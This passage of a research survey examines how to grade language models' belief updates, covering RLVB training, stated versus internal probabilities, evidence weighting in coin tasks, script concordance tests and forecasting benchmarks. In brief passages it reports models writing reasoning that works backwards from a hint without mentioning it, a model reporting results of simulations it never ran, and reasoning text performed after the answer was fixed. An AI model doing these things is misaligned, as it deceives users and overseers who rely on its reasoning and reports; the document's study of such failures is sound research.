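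The log-ratio formula behind ΔBelief-RL also avoids this problem. It gives a reward of 2.77 in the first case, where the probability of the true possibility rises from 1/16 to 1, and 2.08 in the second, where it rises to 1/2. Of the four confirmation measures, only Z gives step scores that do not add up to the score for all the evidence together. On Z, three bits of evidence score a total of 0.54 when taken one at a time but 0.47 when taken together, which counts against using Z as a reward for each step.

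Turning negative rewards into zeros can bring the problem back. Suppose an ill patient tests positive, and another test then points just as strongly the other way. Model A's probability of illness rises from 0.10 to 1/3 and falls back to 0.10. The log-ratio formula gives a total reward of zero, but the version that ignores falls gives 1.20, and another pair of conflicting results would add 1.20 more. This matters less in Twenty Questions, where a truthful answer rules out only wrong words, so a sound reasoner never lowers its probability for the true word. Auzina and colleagues made the change because large negative rewards made training unstable.

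Viteri and colleagues analyse which behaviour would earn the most under each reward, without training any models. They prove that the information and Brier rewards always favour better exploration when there are finitely many possibilities, each with a probability above zero. This can fail when there are infinitely many. In one of their examples, an alarm may ring after any delay or may never ring, and an agent can find out at the start whether it ever will. An agent that only waits can never be sure that a silent alarm will stay silent, but given unlimited time it earns the same total of two bits of information as an agent that finds out at the start. Giving later rewards less weight restores the preference for finding out at the start.

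### When the evidence misleads

Telescoping does not remove luck from the rewards. When a healthy patient tests positive, model A updates perfectly and loses 0.30, while model C barely updates and loses only 0.02.

Over many patients this averages out, as it does for any proper score, unless falls count as zero. The table compares the two averages for patients with a positive test, a third of whom are ill.

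| Model | Average reward | Average if falls count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.06 |

When falls count as zero, model B gets the highest reward, because it gains from overreacting when it is right and is not penalized when it is wrong. The version of the reward that worked best for Twenty Questions would therefore be a poor way to grade updates on a medical test.

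Hu and colleagues call the penalty for misleading evidence desirable because it discourages agents from making searches that confuse them. This argument is reasonable if the agent could have chosen a better search, but it does not apply to model A, which responded correctly to a good test that happened to give a wrong result.

### Rewarding actions that fit the evidence

One way to remove this luck is to compare the agent with what the evidence supports instead of with the truth. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) do this in simulated tasks in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB). The simulator contains the rules that connect the hidden answer to what the agent sees, so it can calculate the exact posterior after every step.

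In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of 1/2. A program called the teacher looks ahead using these exact probabilities and calculates that a guess would be right half the time, while lifting one more cup would show where the cylinder is but take one extra step. The agent's reward depends, on a log scale, on how likely the teacher would be to take the same action. Lifting either remaining cup scores about 0. Answering "cup 4" scores about −7.4 whether or not the cylinder is there, whereas a reward for right answers would give full credit for a lucky guess.

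The researchers trained three models that work with images and text on HiddenGames, a set of seven games that includes the cups task and Minesweeper. They tested the models on new rounds of those games and on two sets of tasks the models had never seen. Pro-Worlds has picture puzzles viewed through a small moving window, and RoboQuest has robot tasks in simulated kitchens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

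| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| None, but the model writes down its belief | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Reward for right answers | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Reward for right answers, plus a language model's grade for the stated belief | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

On average, RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 points, while the same kind of training with a reward for right answers lowered it by 1.0. Part of that difference arises because the RLVB agents listed the answers they still considered possible before each action, and the agents rewarded only for right answers did not. Writing the list adds 3.8 points without any training.

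RLVB mainly taught agents to wait for more evidence before answering. Sin and colleagues counted how often agents had sufficient evidence when they answered, which usually meant that the best answer had an exact probability of at least 0.95. On HiddenGames, this share rose from 8% of attempts before training to 51% after it. With the same amount of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate, so the gain did not come from reading the evidence better. Trained agents sometimes waited too long, and the share of HiddenGames attempts that ended without an answer rose from 7% to 19%.

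The researchers also tried rewarding the agent's written list for matching the exact posterior. They tested this reward alone on one model. Its accuracy on HiddenGames was 24.6%, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model that wrote lists, and its accuracy on RoboQuest fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Adding this reward to the reward for actions made lists from two of the three models match the posterior exactly more often on HiddenGames, but did not improve any model's overall accuracy.

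This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that training a model to state better beliefs will by itself produce better answers. It does not directly test grading by the change in belief, because a list of possible answers cannot show that one is more probable than another. The reward also depended only on what each list contained, not on how the list had changed.

RLVB requires the starting probability of each hidden answer and the probability of each observation given that answer. A simulator provides these for the cups, but they aren't known for Abigail's election news. The RoboQuest results make this limitation less serious. Agents trained on other games did much better on those tasks, even though the tasks have no exact posterior, so the habit of waiting for enough evidence seems to carry over.

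The untrained models often acted against the beliefs they had written down. When the evidence was insufficient and their own list still named several possible answers, they answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the set of tasks. After RLVB, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

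## Do a model's stated probabilities show what it believes?

A grader needs one stated probability to score a forecast against its outcome. Users will act on that number, so it is fair to score it even if it doesn't match what the model believes. A grader scoring an update compares two stated probabilities and treats the difference as a change in the model's belief. If either number differs from what the model believed when it gave it, the grader may fault the model for an update it never made.

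If a model always overstates its log-odds by the same amount, the error cancels when the grader subtracts the log-odds before the evidence from the log-odds after it. But suppose a model has exactly model A's beliefs and halves its log-odds whenever it states them. It would give 0.25 before the positive test and 0.41 after it. The implied likelihood ratio would be 2.1 instead of 4.5, and the model would seem to underreact.

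A supporter of grading updates could make no claim about belief and grade only the change in the model's stated probabilities. A doctor could still use the grade to judge how far to trust a revised estimate. But the grade would no longer show how well the model reasons, which was the main purpose of grading updates.

### Four ways to read a belief

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it for a probability. The best evidence for this method comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models cases about patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in the game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Each case came with 16 questions. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for rougher ratings, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether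 to take a bet. The researchers then looked for a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, that would predict answers they had held back.

In the strongest models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, but in weak models it had much less. Weak models also changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

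This is good support for trusting a single probability at the time the model states it, but measuring an update requires two. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A prior from one run and a posterior from another may therefore come from different reasoning, and the difference between them may have little to do with the evidence.

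A model's stated probabilities also depend on the format of the question. *Hearsay or Fact?* compared asking for a single probability with asking for five candidate probabilities and a weight for each. The second format produced fewer answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 setups. It also changed how far a sentence of evidence appeared to move the model, with effects ranging from a drop of 13.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. Repeating the same question helps little. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for each forecast five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time, so averaging them removed little error.

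Researchers can check a model's stated probabilities against its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* starts from the idea that a stated probability should reflect all the information the model has about a question, such as whether a patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 chance of illness but recommends treatment for only 50 of them. If illness turns out to be more common in those 50 than in the other 50, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probabilities left out. The study found such information in clinical tasks, though only a little in the strongest models. Passing this test shows less than failing it, because a model that chose both its probabilities and its decisions at random would also pass.

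Instead of asking a model directly, a grader can look up the probability it assigns to a word such as "ill" as its next word. This avoids relying on the model's description of itself, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which depend on wording as well as belief. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that a direct question needs no such access and lets the model reason before it answers. Studies disagree about which method is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that this can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are the same.

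A third method is to have a judge model read the reasoning and estimate the writer's belief, as He and colleagues did for the Martingale Score. The judge can follow a belief from step to step without interrupting the model, but it misses anything the model does not write down.

The last method is a probe, a small program trained to read a belief from a model's internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to estimate whether a model's claims were false, and the estimates were well calibrated. But the probes were trained to predict the judgments of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the claims with a web search. A reading of 0.80 therefore means that the activity resembles the activity that accompanied claims Gemini rejected. The model may contain that information without using it. Changing the activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour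 also changes would be a better test of whether the model uses the information.

### When the readings disagree about an update

Kim and colleagues, in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o different kinds of evidence and measured their confidence by asking the models to state it, by using token probabilities, and by checking how often many sampled answers agreed. Both models are now old, but few studies have compared the methods so directly. The table shows GPT-4o's stated confidence on 200 science questions.

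| Evidence given | Average confidence | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Supporting | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Supporting, plus some sentences that contradict it | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 0.700 |

The models' confidence rose after supporting evidence and fell after conflicting evidence, but it fell slightly more after irrelevant evidence. Passages from a completely different field were less disruptive than passages about another question in the same field, so the models may have had trouble recognising that related passages were irrelevant.

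On maths problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy dropped from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may have switched to the answer that the false working supported, in which case its rise in confidence was not an update in the wrong direction.

Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence, for example by attributing it to a reputable source or to an anonymous post. Stronger evidence significantly raised both stated and sampled confidence, but it did not raise token probabilities. For the same models and questions, a grader using token probabilities would conclude that the models ignored the quality of the evidence, while a grader using either of the other measures would conclude that they noticed it.

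### The same answer on different evidence

Knowing a model's current probability exactly may not be enough to grade its next update. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. Someone who starts by treating every possible chance as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads. That probability is 0.50 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. But if 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, it should rise to 0.70 in the first case and only 0.57 in the second.

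Li and colleagues call the present prediction the *content* of a belief. Its *weight* is the number of new observations it is worth. The two beliefs above have the same content, 0.50, but weights of 2 and 40. To measure the weight, the researchers give a model some old tosses, add m new ones, and fit this equation to its answers:

new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

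The slope a shows how much the old evidence still counts, and S shows how much the new evidence counts. The weight is then

w = m·a/S

A sound reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones would have an a of 0.780 and an S of 0.195, which gives a w of 64. In one condition, Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model tested, had an a of 0.23 and an S of 0.42, so it treated the 64 old tosses as if there had been only about 9.

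The models received the old tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary, such as "21 heads and 43 tails", which contains the same evidence about the coin. Li and colleagues also asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and the chance of heads on the next toss, two questions that should have the same answer. The table shows how much weight each model gave to 64 observations. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

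| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
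| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Each record and each summary should have counted as 64 observations, but in the models' estimates the records counted as 20 to 53 and the summaries as 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. A simpler test that needs no equation gave a similar result. The researchers paired records and summaries that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did both move by similar amounts.

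Li and colleagues think that the models keep an answer but no count of the evidence behind it, and recompute the weight from the text each time. When they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later parts of Llama's computation, content and weight both fell to about a third of their former values. They also installed beliefs by altering the models' internal activity. In the two 8B models, 16 new tosses removed most of an installed belief, while an unrelated passage about a library left it in place. An internal reading taken before the new tosses would not have shown how fragile the belief was.

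Written reasoning largely solved the problem in the three models that used it. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. 64 observations then counted as 58 to 67, whether the prompt gave them as a summary or a full record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms close to their full weight, though Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of a record. This method depends on having observations to count. When the prompt gave only a source's claim about the coin's chance of heads and how often that source had been right before, the reasoning models used different rules to combine the claim with the tosses.

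Even if these models made no mistakes, their stated probabilities would not always give a grader enough information to check an update. As evidence that the next toss will be heads, the 16 new tosses have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for a reasoner who has seen two tosses and 1.3 for one who has seen 40. A grader who knows only that the model's current stated probability is 0.50 cannot tell which ratio to use. The disease case avoids this problem because the test's error rates are known, so the grader needs only the prior of 0.10. If the model had to learn the error rates from earlier patients, the grader would also need to know how many patients it had seen.

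### Believing for the reasons given

A juror may hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty but vote to convict only because of the defendant's accent. The juror has good reasons for the verdict but does not hold it for those reasons. Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the reasons for which it is held the basing relation. Many think this relation is causal, meaning that evidence is the basis of a belief if it produces or sustains the belief.

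The philosopher Keith Lehrer challenged that view with the case of a lawyer who becomes convinced of a client's innocence by reading tarot cards. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for it and sees that it is sound, but still believes only because of faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows the client is innocent. Many philosophers disagree, partly because the lawyer would have believed the same thing without the argument.

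Language models sometimes do worse than Lehrer's lawyer by constructing their reasoning to fit an answer they were given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. In an earlier study cited by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when reasoning models relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

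*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that, even without planted hints, models can answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, with reasoning that supports each answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful.

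Some researchers think this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava's argument that written reasoning which leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being false. This is a fair defence of the model's honesty, but someone grading the model's updates will still misjudge the evidence if a hint moved the probability and the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

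*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of timing. The researchers tracked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B through multiple-choice questions in three ways. They used a probe to predict the model's own final answer from its internal activity, which avoids the problem of outside labels. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they had a judge model read the text so far and name the answer it indicated, if any.

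On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the judge could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the judge both improved gradually as the reasoning went on. This difference between the question types was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

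The extra text need not be deceptive, since a student who knows an answer may also write out the working. But a judge who treats the text as a record of the model's belief will place the change in belief too late, and may report a gradual update when the model was confident from the start. The text was not all performance, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found large shifts in belief, though not reliably at the same moment.

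In the coin experiment, the written reasoning clearly did drive the answer. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes miscounted the heads in a record. In 183 pieces of reasoning, its written count and the true count implied different answers, and the model followed the written count in 179 of them. This fits a pattern that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes: written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Judges of reasoning steps should therefore expect to learn most from hard problems, because on easy ones the explanation they grade may have had no part in producing the answer.

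### Agents that record no change of mind

A grader who wants to compare two of an agent's beliefs may find that the agent recorded neither. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) asked agents running on GPT-5.5 which crystal structures a particular simulation favours for a family of compounds, and why. An agent that made a plan, carried it out and revised it spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. That is an average over only three runs, and the agent may have changed its mind without writing it down.

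Takahara and Mizoguchi propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol as a remedy. The agent must register each hypothesis with a probability and a reason for it. It can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and it must certify that any computed result is trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.80 or above, and refuted only at 0.20 or below. Under these rules, the agent updated a belief after 78% of the steps in which it recorded evidence.

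The resulting log contains the information needed to grade the agent's updates. One hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and another dropped from 0.50 to 0.14. So the agent treated the evidence as favouring the first hypothesis by about six to one and counting against the second by about the same factor. An expert could dispute those figures, which would be impossible with the planning agent.

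Under the protocol, the agent still chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so the numbers may not show what it believes. The thresholds also give it an incentive to state 0.80 to close a question. Takahara and Mizoguchi interpret the clear gap between the final probabilities of supported and refuted hypotheses as a sign that evidence decided the verdicts, but the thresholds guarantee much of that gap.

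Every hypothesis to which the agent initially gave a probability above 0.70 ended up supported. The agent may have been right to be confident, since many of these hypotheses combined or refined earlier ones that it had already tested. It may also have chosen tests that were too easy for the hypotheses it favoured. We can't tell which from the log, because the agent chose both the tests and the probabilities.

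### What would settle the question

Smolin and Wilder's method could be extended to belief updates. Researchers would ask a model all 16 questions about a patient, give it a test result with known error rates, and ask them all again in the same line of reasoning. The stated probabilities, the decisions, and a probe trained on the model's own answers would each imply a likelihood ratio. If the ratios roughly agreed for both weak and strong evidence, the model's beliefs would have really changed, and graders could use the stated probabilities as a fair measure of that change. If only the stated probabilities followed the test result, the model would have learned to report good updates without acting on them.

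The coin experiment suggests that researchers should also test models that state the same prior after seeing different amounts of evidence, presented both in full and in summary. If a model's beliefs were stable, new evidence would change its stated probability less when it had seen more earlier evidence, in either format.

To test the basing relation, a grader has to change the reasons given for the estimate. *Position* (2026) describes a method that alters the factor presented as decisive in the written reasoning, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If model A's reasoning gives the 20% false-alarm rate as the basis for its estimate of 1/3, a grader can lower that rate to 10% and ask again in a fresh conversation. The estimate should rise to 1/2. If it stays at 1/3, the estimate did not rest on the false-alarm rate, even though the original update was the right size.

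## Where does the right size of an update come from?

Nobody disputes how far the positive test should move a belief, because its error rates come from counting patients, but most evidence comes without such counts. Critics of grading by updates object that the reference update is either the answer to a toy problem or somebody's opinion. This objection is serious because a grader with the wrong reference will penalise good updates and reward bad ones. So far, researchers have calculated reference updates, asked panels of experts for them, or taken them from crowds of forecasters.

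### Calculated answers

A researcher who writes the rules of a task can work out what anyone should believe at each point in it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did this in *BayesBench* with coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They showed 100 flips, one at a time, to seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. After tracking the probability that each model gave to "heads" as its answer, they compared it with the (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula from the coin experiment described earlier. The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.50 and the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues had blamed errors with coins mainly on bad priors, but Samanta and colleagues suspect that the good updating in Gupta's study depended on the circumstances.

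Neither behavior is certainly a fault, even in a task this simple. The prompt was "Predict the next flip", and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A large model that put nearly all its probability on "heads" may have been choosing an answer rather than reporting how likely heads was. The formula also assumes that every possible bias was equally likely at the start. After 8 heads in 10 flips, it gives 0.75. Someone who expected a roughly fair coin, as firmly as if they had already seen 10 heads in 20 flips, should say 0.60. The small models' caution could reflect a sensible prior like this one.

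In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings from one viewer, worked out which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted the viewer's rating of one more film. Samanta and colleagues measured how much of a model's probability would have to move to match the reference. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, that share fell from 61% to 45% for the viewer's type but rose from 28% to 53% for the new rating. However, the reference used the full spread of each type's ratings, while the models saw only the averages. A model that knows only that one type gives a film 3.8 stars on average may put most of its probability on 4 stars, although real ratings vary more than that. Samanta and colleagues accept that this difference would be expected to produce some gap.

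*From Prompts to Posteriors* avoids this mismatch with a test called ProteinWorld, which gives the model all the information the reference uses. The model runs up to six experiments to classify an invented protein into one of eight classes. Its prompt contains the prior, the typical attributes of each class, and the chance of each experimental result given those attributes. Without reasoning, the newer models often ranked the right class first but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, all five models gave the true class at least 0.30 less probability, on average, than an exact reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three models that offered it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the exact reasoner.

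A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so the answer has to come from simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but without a way to run code, it approximated too crudely or reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact reasoner. These results are impressive, but ProteinWorld states every probability in the prompt, so it tests whether a model can calculate an update and doesn't test the harder task of judging how strong a piece of evidence is.

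Some calculated references don't use probabilities. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) presents BeliefTrack, in which a model lists the hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out. In one task, the model sees triples of numbers such as 3, 8, 1, learns whether each fits a hidden rule, and lists the rules that remain possible. In the other, it reads instruments on a faulty circuit and lists the possible faults. A program calculates the correct list after every turn.

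Xu and colleagues tested whether models keep their list when new evidence adds nothing, revise it when someone corrects earlier evidence, and ignore irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed.

| Test | Untrained | With instructions for tracking beliefs | Trained on the rule task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, nothing new | 47% | 49% | 6% |
| Rules, correction | 60% | 69% | 8% |
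| Rules, pressure | 84% | 81% | 19% |
| Circuits, nothing new | 43% | 47% | 20% |
| Circuits, correction | 63% | 64% | 21% |
| Circuits, pressure | 95% | 81% | 35% |

The training rewarded the model for lists that overlapped with the correct one. It also helped with circuits and with pressure, though it included neither. The failure rates are higher than they would be for single attempts, because a test case counts as failed if the model fails any of several attempts. With five independent attempts per case, for example, a model that fails 30% of attempts would fail 83% of cases.

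Calculated references can also serve as training examples. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes training models to imitate the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model.

When a task involves other people, even a calculated update depends on someone's judgment. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, calculated two references for a poker player's beliefs about an opponent's hand. One used only the cards, and the other also used the opponent's bets. The beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B were slightly closer to the first, which suggests that it gave too little weight to the betting. But the second reference is correct only if the opponent plays as the researchers assumed. Samanta and colleagues had no exact reference for their two most realistic tasks, judging disputes from Reddit and deciding how urgently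 a patient needs care, so they used Reddit's verdicts and a dataset's urgency labels.

### Asking a panel of experts

Medical schools have graded changes of belief for decades with script concordance tests. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, describe a question about a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. Examinees are asked to suppose that they were considering a brain abscess and then learned that she had dental work a month ago. They rate how this would change their hypothesis on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no change.

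These questions have no official right answer, so a panel of experts takes the test first. *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* explains that the credit for each answer depends on how many of the experts chose it. The most popular answer earns full credit, and the usual rule gives the others credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose them. Suppose that 9 of 15 experts say the dental work makes an abscess more likely (+1), 4 say it makes no difference, and 2 say it makes an abscess less likely (−1). These answers earn 1, 0.44 (4/9) and 0.22 (2/9). *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) takes close agreement with the panel as a sign that an examinee makes the best use of the information.

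Liam McCoy and colleagues put 750 such questions to ten language models in a study published in *NEJM AI* (2025). An early version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. The best models did as well as students on several of the exams but not as well as senior residents or attending physicians. Models trained to reason chose the ends of the scale too often. Education News Canada's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that models also often failed to identify new information as irrelevant.

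All of these models are now old, and the scoring rule has problems. In the abscess example, it gives some credit for moving in either direction, although the dental work can't make an abscess both more and less likely. It also rewards a model that never updates. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that answering 0 to every question on three real tests would score 52.2, 53.2 and 51.7 out of 100. On the first test, the average medical student scored 51.6. Gemini's 52.1% is close to these figures, though it came from different questions.

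Removing most of the questions whose most popular answer is 0 would make this trick fail. Lubarsky and colleagues showed that this works for one test, but they warn that it leaves fewer questions to check whether an examinee can recognise irrelevant information, which McCoy's models were weak at.

The choice of panel also changes the scores. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compares how 985 students scored against panels with different levels of experience. With 20 people on each panel, the median score was 69.1 against residents, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones. That 3.7-point range is almost as large as o3's lead over GPT-4o. The choice of panel matters less for ranking models than for comparing a model's score with a fixed standard, since a stricter panel may lower every score by a similar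 amount.

The scale's wording has a subtler flaw. In the version that Lubarsky and colleagues print, +1 means "more likely", which describes a change in probability, but +2 means "certain or almost certain", which describes a final probability. The scale therefore mixes Carnap's "firmer" with his "firm". Our positive test raises one patient's probability of illness from 0.10 to 1/3, which is a +1. It raises another's from 0.90 to 0.976, which is arguably a +2, although the evidence is the same. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* notes that the five-point scale can mislead panels and that some critics recommend three points instead. Using three points might reduce the confusion, but it would discard most of the information about the size of an update, which a grader needs.

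### Emergency physicians and a better score

In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) fixed several of these problems. They built 194 cases from the notes of real emergency patients. Each case starts with three to five possible diagnoses and then adds findings one at a time. After each finding, the model rates how much that finding changes the likelihood of one diagnosis, then ranks the whole list again. Every point on the rating scale describes a change. For example, +2 means that the finding "strongly increases the likelihood". Two emergency physicians scored each item separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The physicians made 2,555 annotations in all.

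Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. Answering +2 when the physicians say −2 carries four times the penalty of answering +1 when they say +2. A model that always answers 0 gets half marks on an ordinary script concordance test, but its kappa is exactly 0 because its answers don't vary with the physicians'.

| Model | Agreement with the physicians' updates | Agreement when also given a physician's reasons |
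|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The physicians' reasons helped every model. Mehandru and colleagues think this may show that the models were weak at updating, not only in medical knowledge. But some of the reasons nearly give away the answer. For example, one physician wrote that abdominal tenderness is not typical of a pulmonary embolism, "making it the least likely diagnosis".

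The 0.69 is hard to judge because Mehandru and colleagues don't give a kappa for the two physicians' agreement on updates. The physicians gave the same score only 52.6% of the time, but many of their disagreements may have been by a single point. The final rankings of the diagnoses allow a fairer comparison, and on these the physicians agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them. The physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the models' correlations with the agreed ranking ranged from 0.44 to 0.63.

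A panel of two or three experts is also small. Lubarsky and colleagues cite research showing that important exams need at least 15 experts for stable scores, and that reliability drops sharply with fewer than 10. Mehandru and colleagues chose three because of the expertise and work involved.

Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, asked people to judge either how probable a hypothesis was or how strongly a piece of evidence affected it. With the same material used for both, judgments of impact were more accurate and more consistent over time. This supports asking a panel of experts directly how strong a finding is, as script concordance tests do, instead of asking for a probability before and after the finding and working out the difference. For the grade in log-odds, the best question may be how many times more often the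 finding occurs in patients with the disease than in those without it, because an answer such as "about four times" is a likelihood ratio, while a script concordance rating such as +1 is not.

### Following a crowd of forecasters

A panel isn't needed for questions that a crowd is already forecasting. On Metaculus, hundreds of people may forecast the same event and revise their probabilities as news arrives. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used these revisions to build a test called EvolveCast. It has 1,613 pairs of a yes/no question and a news item, and every question has at least 100 individual forecasts. A model gives its confidence from 1 to 10 on the date of the question, and again on the date of the news item after seeing a short extract. The researchers compare the change in the model's confidence with the change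 in the crowd's forecast.

They prefer the crowd's forecast to the final outcome because scoring an update against the outcome would require the model to foresee what happened later. They argue that the crowd's forecast approximates what a reasonable person would have believed at the time. Averaging proper scores over many events would also remove the effect of luck, but the crowd's forecast provides a reference for each news item before the outcome is known.

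Yuan and colleagues tested three small reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the models did badly. Their stated confidence moved in the same direction as the crowd's forecast, or stayed the same when it did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Guessing at random between up, down and no change would be right 33% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move too little, but these figures don't support the claim that they often get the direction right.

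The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49%. This resembles what Tentori and colleagues found in people, though the test of the models used the crowd's answer as a proxy for the truth.

Some of the poor results may come from using the crowd's forecast as the reference. The models could only move in steps of about ten percentage points, but any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. A model that stayed at 6 out of 10 while the crowd went from 60% to 61% was marked wrong. The crowd's change also covers the whole period since the question's date, when its members may have read dozens of articles, while the model's change reflects one extract. However, in a separate test where models saw all the news items collected for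 the question, the larger models agreed with the crowd less often than before. Reading more therefore doesn't fully explain the crowd's advantage, unless the collected items left out whatever had changed its forecast.

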